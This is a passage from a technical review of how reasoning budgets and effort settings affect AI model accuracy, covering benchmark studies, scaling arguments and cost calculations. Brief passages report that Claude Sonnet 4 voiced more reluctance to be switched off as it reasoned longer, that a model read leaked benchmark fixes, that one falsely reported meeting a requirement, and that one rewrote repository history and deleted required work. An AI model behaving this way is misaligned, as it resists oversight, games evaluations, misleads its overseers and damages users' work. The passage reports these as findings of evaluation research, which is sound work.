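McFadyen and colleagues then asked whether newer models solve harder tasks, solve the same tasks more often, or use fewer tokens. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it. Using a regression, they estimated that the share of tasks within reach was higher for the newest model than for the oldest by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the cyber suite and 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models solved tasks within their reach more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench. The newest model needed about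 a quarter of the oldest one's output tokens on cyber tasks, but token use did not clearly change on FrontierMath or HLE.

These are averages over tasks. AISI adds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

The token budget also changes how fast progress appears to be. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. On cyber tasks, the best models had a time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and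 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million.

### Human working time and the fewest tokens

AISI also compared the fewest tokens any agent used to solve each task with the time a skilled person would need, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. This lowest token count grew with task length, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, where 1.0 means that a task twice as long needs twice the tokens.

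The benchmark curves rise steadily partly because the tasks, which take people anywhere from minutes to days, need token budgets that span several orders of magnitude. A fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed the 32-step exercise with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that the exercise would take an expert about 20 hours.

AISI summarises the relationship as thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise faster than the stated exponent implies. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so with an exponent of 1.0 a week-long task would need 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, or 12 million if the one-minute task needed 5,000. The exponent would fit better if it described human time as a function of tokens. The plot also leaves out long tasks that needed more tokens than the budget allowed,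 because a task that no agent solved has no lowest-token successful run. Human time is useful for estimating the order of magnitude of a token budget, but not for setting it precisely.

### More compute per task, or larger tasks?

If models use more tokens every year, progress might depend on spending that can't keep growing. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that total token use is the wrong way to judge whether this is happening. He proposes measuring the cost of an AI's work as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task.

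Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and a model completes a one-hour task for $2. If its successor completes an eight-hour task for $16, token spending has risen eightfold, but the model still costs 2% as much as a person. Greenblatt sees this as doing larger tasks, and it can continue without making AI less competitive. If the successor needs $400, it costs 50% as much as a person, and one more doubling would make the costs equal. He reserves the term "inference scaling" for this second case. He suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as AI systems' gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but his charts illustrated the idea with invented data.

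Ord replied with METR's measurements of time horizon against cost. He estimated by eye that, for some models, the horizon at first grew as about the fifth power of compute, much faster than the proportional growth in Greenblatt's charts. But newer models didn't always beat older ones at every cost, and their most cost-effective point could be more expensive, even per hour of human work. Greenblatt answered that these curves come from stopping an agent early, so they don't show the best result achievable at each cost. An agent that leaves an essential part until the end does badly at small budgets, although it might have worked differently if it had been told the limit. Ord accepted this point.

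AISI's later results give some support to each side. The roughly proportional token floor fits Greenblatt's view that larger tasks take more work. But when AISI raised the budget 20-fold, the time horizon of the best models grew only sevenfold, so the tokens allowed per hour of human work nearly tripled. That result compares two budgets for one generation of models, whereas the dispute is about successive generations. A commenter on Redwood Research's copy of the post proposed a more direct test, checking whether inference costs are doubling faster than time horizons.

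### Success on a single open problem

A benchmark's accuracy curve can hide very different profiles for individual problems, and evaluators rarely measure a single problem at many compute budgets. OpenAI (2026) measured how often its models succeeded with different amounts of compute on the unit distance problem, a research problem that one of its models had just solved. The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero.

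Longer reasoning should be compared with repeated attempts that use the same number of tokens. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time, at least one of two independent attempts succeeds 3.96% of the time, and at least one of four 7.8%. A single run of twice the length is therefore the better use of tokens only if it succeeds more than 3.96% of the time. In *On LLM Math Capabilities*, Rybin (2026) made this comparison with OpenAI's curve for one problem and found that longer reasoning improved success faster than additional attempts did. But OpenAI chose the problem because a model had already solved it, so the curve doesn't show how success would change on other open problems.

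Rybin also estimated that the successful reasoning took at most 1 to 2 million tokens and cost less than $100. He started from the 120 pages of summarised reasoning that OpenAI had published and assumed that the original was 20 times as long. The estimate covers only the successful run. If one run in ten succeeds, the expected cost of a success is ten times as high, plus the cost of checking the failures.

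A second result shows that success on an open problem can be repeatable. The sum-product conjecture says, roughly, that a finite set of numbers must produce either nearly as many distinct sums or nearly as many distinct products as possible. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reports that the model disproved it in seven of eight independent trials. In the eighth, the model left the argument incomplete and didn't present it as finished. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 47% to nearly 100%.

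Announced successes are a biased sample, however, because developers seldom publish the problems their models failed to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) addressed this by fixing a list of 68 open problems in advance and reporting the result for each. Five models had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof that a computer could check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. These results may understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and still fail to formalise it. Because the test used a single budget, it does not show how much a larger one would raise the success rate.

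## Where accuracy levels off or falls

Suppose a model answers the same 100 problems with 4,000 tokens per problem and then with 8,000, and its score rises from 60 to 62. Two wrong answers may have become right with no other changes, or twelve may have become right while ten became wrong. In the second case, the extra tokens hurt almost as often as they helped. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

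### Gains and losses

Let G be the number of problems that go from wrong to right when the budget rises from b to b′, and L the number that go from right to wrong. If C is the number of correct answers, then

C(b′) − C(b) = G − L

Problems whose result doesn't change cancel out, so the identity holds for any model, benchmark and way of varying the budget, provided each problem has one marked answer at each budget. Accuracy rises when G is larger than L, falls when L is larger, and levels off when they are equal, whether both are zero or both are large.

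If an evaluator applies several bare caps to the same runs, L is always zero. Losses appear only when the evaluator forces answers, states budgets, varies effort settings or uses separate runs.

Gains can only come from problems the model gets wrong, and losses only from problems it gets right. Let g be the share of wrong answers that one more doubling of the budget corrects, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy A then changes by

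ΔA = (1 − A) · g − A · h

which is zero when A = g/(g + h). If each doubling corrects 10% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones, accuracy settles at 67%. A model that starts at 40% gains four points from the next doubling, while one that starts at 90% loses 3.5. Real rates vary with the problem and the budget, but the formula shows why falls are most likely on tasks that a model already does well with little thinking.

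Losses, where a model solves a problem at the lower budget but fails at the higher one, also occur when extra compute has no effect. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem at either budget, independent runs at the two budgets have a 25% chance of showing a gain and a 25% chance of showing a loss. A count of losses is therefore not evidence of harm unless it is compared with the count of gains.

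Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) counted how often accuracy levelled off and how often it fell for eight models from 2026 in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* One of their comparisons uses DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software engineering tasks.

| Model and test | Effort setting | Gains | Losses | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling, GPQA-Diamond | low to medium | 21 | 5 | +16 |
| GLM-5.2, DeepSWE | high to max | 18 | 8 | +10 |
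| GPT-5.6-sol, TerminalBench | high to extra high | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSWE | high to extra high | 7 | 12 | −5 |

On TerminalBench each model had one run per task, while on the other two tests a task counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. With more effort, GPT-5.6-sol went from 76 solved tasks to 73 out of 89, losing 8 and gaining 5. If effort made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen 58% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5's split of 12 to 7, the figure is 36%. Only Inkling's gain is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers also say that the losses on agent tasks occur at rates comparable to chance.

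### Plateaus with many problems still unsolved

Oladri and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, on 200 problems from each of three benchmarks. They capped thinking at 256 to 4,096 tokens and also ran the model without a cap. The smallest sufficient budget was 256 tokens on both GSM8K and MATH-500, but the bootstrap interval was much narrower on GSM8K, from 256 to 512 tokens.

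Without a cap, the model scored 74.0% on GSM8K and 62.5% on MATH-500, so there were still 52 and 75 wrong answers for longer reasoning to fix. Nie and colleagues measured 93% on GSM8K for Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, without any thinking phase. The plateau therefore reflects how well this particular model corrects its own mistakes, and doesn't show that grade-school problems need only 256 tokens of thought.

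AIME had no smallest sufficient budget, because even the 4,096-token cap didn't reach 95% of the model's uncapped accuracy of 59.5%. The model finished 56.5% of the uncapped runs, using about 4,100 tokens on average, and 96.5% of those answers were right. The other 43.5% were still going at the 10,000-token limit, and only 11.5% of them were right. Among the hardest third of the problems, all 18 finished runs were right and all 41 unfinished ones were wrong. But a problem's position in the exam, a rough guide to its difficulty, explained less than a fifth of the variation in whether runs finished.

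The researchers argue that the missing value reflects runs that never end and doesn't mean that more budget helps. The second claim is doubtful, because a cap of 4,096 tokens interrupts many runs if finished runs average 4,100, and the uncapped model solved at least six more of the 200 problems. But a limit above 10,000 would probably add little, because models trained on another model's outputs are prone to endless loops. An evaluator who sees accuracy level off at high token limits should read some of the unfinished runs.

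### Budgets that the model doesn't use

Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, measured the effect of thinking on about 4,300 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. They set the thinking allowance to zero, 1,024 or 8,192 tokens, with a separate limit of 4,096 tokens for the answer. They checked the logs and found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did no thinking at the zero setting. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions, so the researchers excluded it from the comparison between thinking and not thinking.

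| Model | No thinking | Up to 1,024 tokens | Up to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.20% | 73.37% | 73.94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.11% | 68.11% | 70.22% |

Switching from no thinking to an allowance of 8,192 thinking tokens raised accuracy by 12.74 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the allowance from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added between 0.48 and 2.10 points across the four models compared. GPT-5.4 gained 0.57 points from that increase, or about 25 more correct answers out of 4,348 questions.

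Preet and colleagues conclude that turning thinking on matters much more than increasing the thinking budget. This is true of GPT-5.4 but not of Claude Sonnet 4. With the smaller budget, Claude Sonnet 4 used 406 thinking tokens per question and scored exactly the same as it did without thinking, so its entire gain came from the larger budget.

The eightfold increase in the allowance also led to a much smaller increase in use. At the larger allowance, the four models averaged between 590 and 1,611 thinking tokens, or 7% to 20% of the limit. Average use rose by only 342 to 788 tokens. The results therefore show that these models did little thinking on multiple-choice questions, and are weak evidence about the effect of using several thousand more tokens.

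### Ceilings, leaks and lost agents

A curve also flattens when a model already solves nearly every problem in a benchmark. On the 2026 AIME, with ten attempts at each of 30 problems, GPT-5.6-sol scored 96.7% at low effort, 97.7% at medium, and 99.7% at both high and extra high. At high effort it got only one of 300 attempts wrong, so extra-high effort could gain at most one more correct attempt, and the test can't show whether it helps on mathematics. The curve can also be flat when a model is too weak for the task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, points out that extra compute mostly repeats failures in that case, and adds little when the model already solves most of the questions. The benefits are largest in between.

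Leaked answers can also make accuracy appear to rise with effort when it has levelled off. The software in SWE-Bench Pro, as originally distributed, contained its own revision history, which often included the correct fix. Sun, Kwon and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol read the official fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. Over the same range, its accuracy on their 44 tasks rose from 61.4% to 77.3%, a gain of 7 tasks. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, this rise disappeared, and the scores from low to extra high were 59.1%, 56.8%, 61.4% and 59.1%. With one run of 44 tasks per setting, a real gain of several points could still have gone undetected.

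An agent may also use its tokens without making progress, like those in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment that kept submitting equivalent answers. It can also reach another limit before it runs out of tokens. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer and allows them 20 steps per round. Moving from low to high effort significantly improved five of ten models and left four unchanged. The tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, dropped from 13.5% to 3.0%. Its repetitive reasoning used up the steps, and it hit the limit in 91.9% of its failed rounds. A higher step limit might have produced a different curve, so the drop is partly a result of the test's design.

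### Tasks designed to make longer reasoning fail

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

| Task | What happens as reasoning gets longer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Count two objects in a prompt padded with irrelevant numbers or code | The model tries to use the padding | Claude Opus 4 falls from nearly 100% to 85–90% with numbers and to about 80% with code |
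| Answer a trivial question worded like a famous paradox | The model applies the paradox's solution | Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 lose accuracy |
| Predict students' grades from their habits | The model gives less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress | Claude Opus 4's errors grow |
| Solve logic puzzles with many interlocking clues | The model tests every arrangement and doubts its own deductions | DeepSeek R1 declines at every puzzle size |
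| Say whether it accepts being switched off | The model expresses more reluctance | Claude Sonnet 4 accepts in 60% of answers at first and 47% later |

In the counting task, a prompt might state that you have an apple and an orange, add irrelevant statements about probabilities, and end with the question of how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. In their reasoning traces, the models mentioned the irrelevant statements, then the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant statements and answered incorrectly. Nearly every answer was right without thinking, so any noticeable change in accuracy from longer reasoning had to be a loss.

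One of the paradox questions says that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. OpenAI's o3 did better on such questions when the researchers added more irrelevant sentences. They suggest that the extra sentences made the paradox harder to recognise, so the model went back to reading the question. In the grades task, a few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed the problem. With them, the model kept relying on study hours, which have a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, at every budget.

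Gema and colleagues compared reasoning lengths in two ways. In the "controlled" setup, they asked for a particular amount of thinking and plotted accuracy against the tokens used. In the "natural" setup, they sampled five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and compared the shortest with the longest. This ranking controls for question difficulty but not for chance differences between samples. DeepSeek R1's largest drop on the counting task, from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements, appeared only in the natural setup, so it doesn't show that stopping R1 earlier would have prevented the errors. Claude Opus 4 declined in both setups, which is much stronger evidence that longer thinking reduced its accuracy.

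Luck could also explain why accuracy on the logic puzzles fell more strongly in the natural setup. A run that happens to make an early mistake on a puzzle meets contradictions, and working through them takes more text. The researchers took the stronger falls as a sign that models judge their own reasoning length badly. When they controlled the length, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered.

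These tasks show that accuracy can fall, but not how often it does in ordinary use. The researchers say they designed most of the tasks to expose flaws. On GSM8K and three other sets of arithmetic problems, the models kept their high accuracy at every length. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Forcing a model to continue

*Does Thinking More always Help?* reports a much larger fall on ordinary mathematics problems. The researchers repeatedly used "Wait" to extend the thinking of three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In one setting, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average thinking grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. Accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME.

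They explain this with a model of spread. Suppose the model's answers follow a bell curve whose centre lies a distance d from the right answer, and that the reward for an answer follows another bell curve centred on the right one. If S is the sum of the two curves' variances, the expected reward is

E[r] = (1/√(2πS)) · e^(−d²/(2S))

The model is most likely to land near the right answer when the spread S equals d². Increasing the spread helps up to that point, but further increases put too much probability on distant answers. In the smallest of the three models, the spread of final answers (measured as entropy) grew with extra thinking, slowly at first and then steeply.

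A model that gets 87% of problems right instead of 82% gives its user more right answers, whatever the cause. The researchers' measurements therefore don't support their conclusion that the early improvement is an illusion, since it comes from spread and not from better reasoning. The bell curves also fit mathematics poorly, because an answer that is off by one earns no credit. The formula is better treated as an analogy than as a derivation of the observed curve.

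These drops in accuracy may not generalize to larger models or to models that think for longer without being forced to. Forcing continues a run long after the model would have stopped, to more than 40 times its usual length in the example above. The models tested were also a kind prone to loops. Adding "Wait" had milder effects on s1-32B and Qwen3.5-4B.

### Checking a reported peak at 12,000 tokens

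Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) make the most specific claim of a peak in *When More Thinking Hurts*. They tested two 32-billion-parameter models, R1-32B and s1-32B, on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They used budget forcing to vary the thinking length from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500, and set the sampling temperature to zero to make the output deterministic. R1-32B's reported accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. They call the decline "overthinking" and say more thinking becomes harmful at about 7,000 tokens.

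The peak is very small, since a drop of 0.9 points on 60 problems is about half a problem. The reported 95% confidence interval for the drop, obtained by resampling, runs from −1.4 to −0.4 points, which is narrower than the 1.67 points that one problem is worth. If the resampling drew 60 problems with one answer each, every resampled difference would be a multiple of 1.67 points, so neither end of the interval could occur.

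The accuracies have the same flaw. With one answer per problem, accuracy on 60 problems must be a multiple of 1/60, such as 36.7% or 38.3%. None of the 14 AIME accuracies reported for the two models is a multiple of 1/60. Averaging over several runs could produce the reported figures, but the paper describes a single deterministic answer per problem and budget.

The counts of gains and losses are a stronger test because gains minus losses must equal the change in the number of correct answers. This holds even when a problem's answer changes several times, since its gains and losses alternate and never differ by more than one. Zhou and colleagues tabulate how often R1-32B's answer changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong between each budget and 16,000 tokens. The last column below converts the reported accuracies into numbers of problems.

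| Starting budget | Gains | Losses | Gains − losses | Change implied by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 118 | 38 | +80 | +10.3 |
| 4,000 | 87 | 52 | +35 | +5.0 |
| 6,000 | 67 | 58 | +9 | +2.8 |
| 8,000 | 43 | 61 | −18 | +0.7 |
| 12,000 | 24 | 79 | −55 | −0.5 |
| 16,000 | 11 | 83 | −72 | 0 |

A net gain of 80 is impossible with 60 problems. If the researchers had pooled about eight runs per problem, 80 would roughly match the 10.3 in the first row. But no number of runs would explain the fourth row, where the counts give a net loss from 8,000 tokens on while the accuracies give a gain.

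The counts also don't match their definition. A count of all changes from a given budget onwards cannot grow as that budget rises, but the losses grow from 38 to 83. No steps remain at 16,000 tokens, so both counts should be zero there, yet the table lists 94 changes. The losses may instead be totals up to each budget, which would explain why they grow but not the size of the net change. There would then be 142 gains from 1,000 tokens on and 83 losses up to 16,000, a net gain of 59, but the number of correct answers rose by only 16 between 500 and 16,000 tokens.

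The paper also has smaller discrepancies. The reported change per 500 tokens between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens is −0.3 points, which adds up to −2.4 points over eight steps, not −0.9. The p-value for the turning point at 7,000 tokens is 0.038 in the text and 0.014 in the table.

To check whether forcing caused the decline, the researchers grouped unforced runs by length and found lower accuracy among the longer ones. Difficulty confounds that comparison, since 78% of the MATH-500 problems in the long runs came from the two hardest levels. The same data also give some reason to suspect forcing, because only 114 of 560 unforced runs on AIME and MATH-500 exceeded 12,000 tokens. About four in five would therefore have needed at least one "Wait" to get that far.

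The paper's AIME results aren't enough to show where accuracy peaks, or that it falls at all. The evidence for a decline is somewhat better on GPQA-Diamond, where accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, but that is a difference of only about five of 198 questions. The researchers also picked the peak after seeing the scores at every budget, which exaggerates any drop after it.

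The case studies still show that models can lose right answers during long reasoning, and they suggest plausible ways this happens. The researchers read 80 changes from right to wrong and judged that in 54 the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected a correct answer. On one combinatorics problem, R1-32B had the right answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens, but by 8,000 it had decided to check for overcounting and had changed the answer to 198. In another 16 cases, the model switched to a different method and made a mistake in it, and in the remaining 10 the text had become repetitive. The paper doesn't reliably show how often models lose right answers.

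### More effort for agents

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, October 2025) tested agents on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. In a widely quoted result, higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", and Sun, Kwon and colleagues repeat this stronger claim. But the 21 comparisons include ties, so one would expect slightly more than half to show equal or lower accuracy even if effort made no difference on average.

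The settings also differed less than their names suggest. The comparison was between no reasoning and "high" reasoning (4,096 tokens) for the three Claude models, and between low and high effort for o4-mini. The result is good evidence that a modest amount of extra thinking often didn't help agents built on 2025 models, but poor evidence that it hurt them.

Later tests on 2026 models use different tasks, so they don't repeat Gema and colleagues' experiments. They mostly show gains, with exceptions for particular models:

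- On the 2026 AIME, the top effort setting gave the best score, alone or tied, for seven of the eight models that Sun, Kwon and colleagues tested. On TerminalBench and the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, it did so for five of eight.
- *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) gives agents five tasks in a row. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 3.40 of them on average at low effort and all five at high effort. In a harder version, the average rose from 1.25 to 4.90.
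- *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents on work inside an organisation. More effort helped Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Astra 6.2, and the models whose reasoning grew most gained most.
- *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that high effort raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered that of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3.7.
- *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) found gains on only some measures of quality. The clearest effect of higher effort was on the resources the agents used.

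A drop in accuracy on one benchmark often doesn't carry over to another. Kimi K3 solved 72 of 89 TerminalBench tasks at high effort and 65 at maximum, but on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro it solved 23 of 44 at high effort and 31 at maximum. GLM-5.2 solved five fewer of the 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks but ten more of the 113 DeepSWE tasks. Some of these differences are probably noise, since each model had only one run per task on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro.

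Kimi K3.1 Pro's accuracy declined at high effort because it thought more about the assigned task and looked around less. In one group of 28 tasks, part of the work was to notice a problem that nobody had assigned. The model passed 52% of its runs at the default setting and 27% at high effort. At high effort it wrote 26% more tokens per run but made 54 tool calls instead of 89, so it read less of the shared files where the problem was.

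Higher effort can also make an agent do more checking without making the checks better. On one TerminalBench task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the official test rejected it. The low-effort run passed. On another task, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort checked its work more often but also rewrote a repository's history, which deleted a change the task required it to keep. Its lower-effort run left the history alone and passed.

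### Whether a fall belongs to the model or the method

A model can give worse results at a higher effort setting because of how its developer trained it to respond to that setting. Sun, Kwon and colleagues describe several training methods. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to follow effort words in the prompt, while Kimi K3's developers penalised runs that exceeded a token budget for each problem. Such training influences the length of the model's output, but doesn't guarantee that the model will solve at a higher setting every problem it solves at a lower one.

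Training can also stop accuracy from falling as reasoning gets longer. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studies models that answer questions about sound. The untrained model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning got longer, and ordinary reinforcement learning gave erratic results with no clear benefit from length. When the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning process, accuracy on the same type of question climbed steadily with length to 76.5%. A second version, which penalised inefficient reasoning, reached 77.1% with 35 to 40 tokens. These chains of thought are very short, so the results don't show how accuracy changes at budgets of thousands of tokens.

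An evaluator can separate the effect of forcing a model to keep reasoning by marking the point where each run would have ended on its own. Cutting a finished trace before that point shows whether the model gives up right answers unprompted. Adding "Wait" after that point shows what happens when the software keeps the model going. Suppose a model has 63 right answers at an earlier cut, 60 at its natural stopping points, and 55 after three extensions. Before allowing for noise, three of the lost answers are due to the model's own reasoning and five to the forcing.

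## Setting a budget in advance

A performance profile shows the accuracy at each budget, but it doesn't show whether that accuracy is worth the compute. Given a price for compute, a user can choose a budget from the curve before the run starts. According to Zilberstein's 1996 survey, fixing the budget in advance is optimal if two conditions hold. The user must know beforehand what an answer of each quality will be worth at each moment, which Zilberstein calls predictable utility. The profile must also be deterministic, meaning that the same amount of computation always gives the same quality, so the user would learn nothing new by monitoring the run.

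Reasoning models don't have deterministic profiles, since two runs on the same problem can differ in length and in their answers. Stopping rules based on the run so far can therefore do better in principle than a fixed budget. But a fixed budget is simpler, so these rules are worth using only if they beat it.

### Spending until the gain equals the price

Let V be the value of a right answer and c the cost of one token. If wrong answers do damage, V includes the damage avoided, so a right answer that earns $60 and a wrong one that costs $40 give V = $100. A run of t tokens has an expected net value of V · Q(t) − c · t. Where the curve has diminishing returns, this is highest when one more token adds exactly as much as it costs:

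V · Q′(t) = c

Under log-linear scaling, Q(t) = a + b · log₂ t, where b is the gain per doubling. The slope is b/(t · ln 2), and solving for t gives

t* = bV / (c · ln 2)

If each doubling of the token budget adds five percentage points of accuracy, a right answer is worth $100 and a million tokens cost $10, then t* is 5/(10 × 0.693), or about 0.72 million tokens. The last doubling, from 0.36 to 0.72 million, costs $3.61 and adds $5 of expected value. The next doubling would also add $5 but cost $7.21.

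The optimal spending is c · t* = bV/ln 2, which doesn't depend on the price of tokens. In the example it is $7.21. If the price halves, the optimal number of tokens doubles and the spending stays the same.

The estimate of b also doesn't have to be precise. An evaluator who measures b at half its true value will set half the right budget, which lowers the net value by $1.39. Measuring b at twice its true value lowers it by $2.21. Both losses are small compared with the $100 value of an answer, so a curve that is too noisy to locate a peak can still be good enough to set a budget.

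A large token budget is worthwhile only when a correct answer is valuable. McFadyen and colleagues found that accuracy on FrontierMath rose 11.7 points with each tenfold increase in tokens, or 3.5 points per doubling. At $10 per million tokens, their cap of 10 million tokens would be the best budget only if a correct answer was worth about $2,000.

The condition V · Q′(t) = c can mislead on an S-shaped curve because it also holds at a point on the early, steepening part, where net value is lower than at nearby budgets. Under bare caps, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on AIME was 0.3% at 4,000 tokens and 65% at 32,000. If a right answer is worth $1 and a million tokens cost $10, the first 4,000 tokens cost 4 cents and add 0.3 cents of expected value. A user who started at zero and stopped at the first step that cost more than it added would never run the model, although a budget of 32,000 tokens costs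 at most 32 cents and has an expected value of 65 cents. The safe method is to calculate the net value at every measured budget and choose the budget where it is highest.

A cap also costs less than its full length, because some runs finish early. Raising the cap by one token costs money only in runs that are still going. If F(b) is the share of runs that finish within b tokens, the condition for the best cap becomes

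V · Q′(b) = c · (1 − F(b))

Counting only the tokens that runs use, rather than the full cap, can change the decision. Raising Qwen3.5-4B's cap from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens added 14 points of accuracy, worth 14 cents. Only 33% of runs were unfinished at 32,000 tokens, so the higher cap adds at most 10,600 tokens per problem on average, which cost 11 cents. The gain is therefore worth more than the extra tokens cost. If every run used its whole allowance, the increase would cost 32 cents and would not be worthwhile.

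### Answers that arrive too late

A price per token penalizes delay gradually, but under a deadline, a right answer that comes too late is as good as none, as Dean and Boddy remarked of planners in 1988. One way to choose a setting under a deadline is to multiply the share of answers that arrive in time by the average value of an answer. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) found in *Late but Valuable* that this product can overstate the value of thinking by a factor of two.

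The researchers simulated an automated laboratory in which a language model decides whether to accept or reject a sample. If the answer is late, the software rejects the sample by default. Accepting a good sample is worth 1, accepting a bad one −1, and rejecting 0, minus a tiny penalty for removing the sample. They specified the measurement noise and the probabilities, so they could calculate the exact expected value of each action. An answer to reject adds nothing, however quickly it arrives, because the software would have rejected the sample anyway.

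Let π be the share of answers that are valid, t̄ the share of valid answers that arrive in time, and v_late and v_on the average gains over the fallback for late and on-time answers. The product of the two averages is too high by

B = π · t̄ · (1 − t̄) · (v_late − v_on)

In the researchers' example, all answers are valid, half arrive in time, and the average gain is 0.2. Multiplying these predicts a gain of 0.1 per decision. But if on-time answers gain 0.05 and late ones 0.35, the system delivers half of 0.05, or 0.025. The formula gives this overestimate of 0.075 as 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3. The error is zero when late and on-time answers gain the same amount on average, or when all answers arrive in time.

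Their main tests used Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, with thinking switched off or at low effort. They first ignored time and measured decision regret, the expected loss compared with the best possible action. Over 1,200 samples, regret was 0.268 without thinking and 0.057 with it. Much of the improvement came from avoiding one kind of mistake. The model could ask to keep working on the sample even though no time was left, and without thinking it often did this when it should have accepted, which accounted for 0.189 of the regret. Medium and high effort brought no detectable further improvement, and high effort raised the latency of the slowest 1% of answers from 8.6 to 14.2 seconds.

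They then limited the choices to accepting or rejecting and imposed deadlines. Thinking added 0.123 per decision with a 60-second deadline and 0.005 with a 2.1-second deadline, which was about the median time a thinking answer took.

In those tests the model answered afresh at each deadline, so its answers could have changed along with their timing. To rule this out, the researchers collected one answer with thinking and one without for each of 1,200 new samples, under a 60-second limit. They then calculated what would have happened with shorter deadlines. At 2.1 seconds, 45% of the thinking answers would have arrived in time. Those gained 0.051 on average, while the late ones gained 0.251. The reason is visible when the answers are sorted by how much the model thought:

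| Thinking tokens | Answers | Average gain over rejecting | Arrived within 2.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 540 | 0.049 | 96.7% |
| 1–150 | 206 | 0.015 | 10.2% |
| 151–400 | 306 | 0.278 | 0% |
| More than 400 | 148 | 0.526 | 0% |

At low effort Claude can skip thinking, and it did so for nearly all the answers that met the deadline. Those answers were worth about as much as answers with thinking switched off. No answer that used more than 150 thinking tokens met the deadline.

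Multiplying the averages predicted that thinking would deliver 0.073 per decision, but it delivered 0.023. Part of that error comes from mixing different kinds of samples. When the researchers multiplied the averages within groups of comparable samples, the prediction fell to 0.047, still twice the true figure. The same calculation was almost exactly right for answers without thinking, which delivered 0.049. The within-group averages therefore made the two modes look about equal, although thinking delivered less than half as much.

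Thinking's advantage was overstated by 0.024 per decision (95% confidence interval 0.017 to 0.032), and by 0.019 in a repeat on 300 new samples. But thinking delivered less than no thinking in the first run and slightly more in the second, by a margin that could be chance. The bias is therefore better established than the conclusion that thinking loses at 2.1 seconds. The results also don't show that thinking made the late answers valuable, because some samples may both need more thought and offer more to gain.

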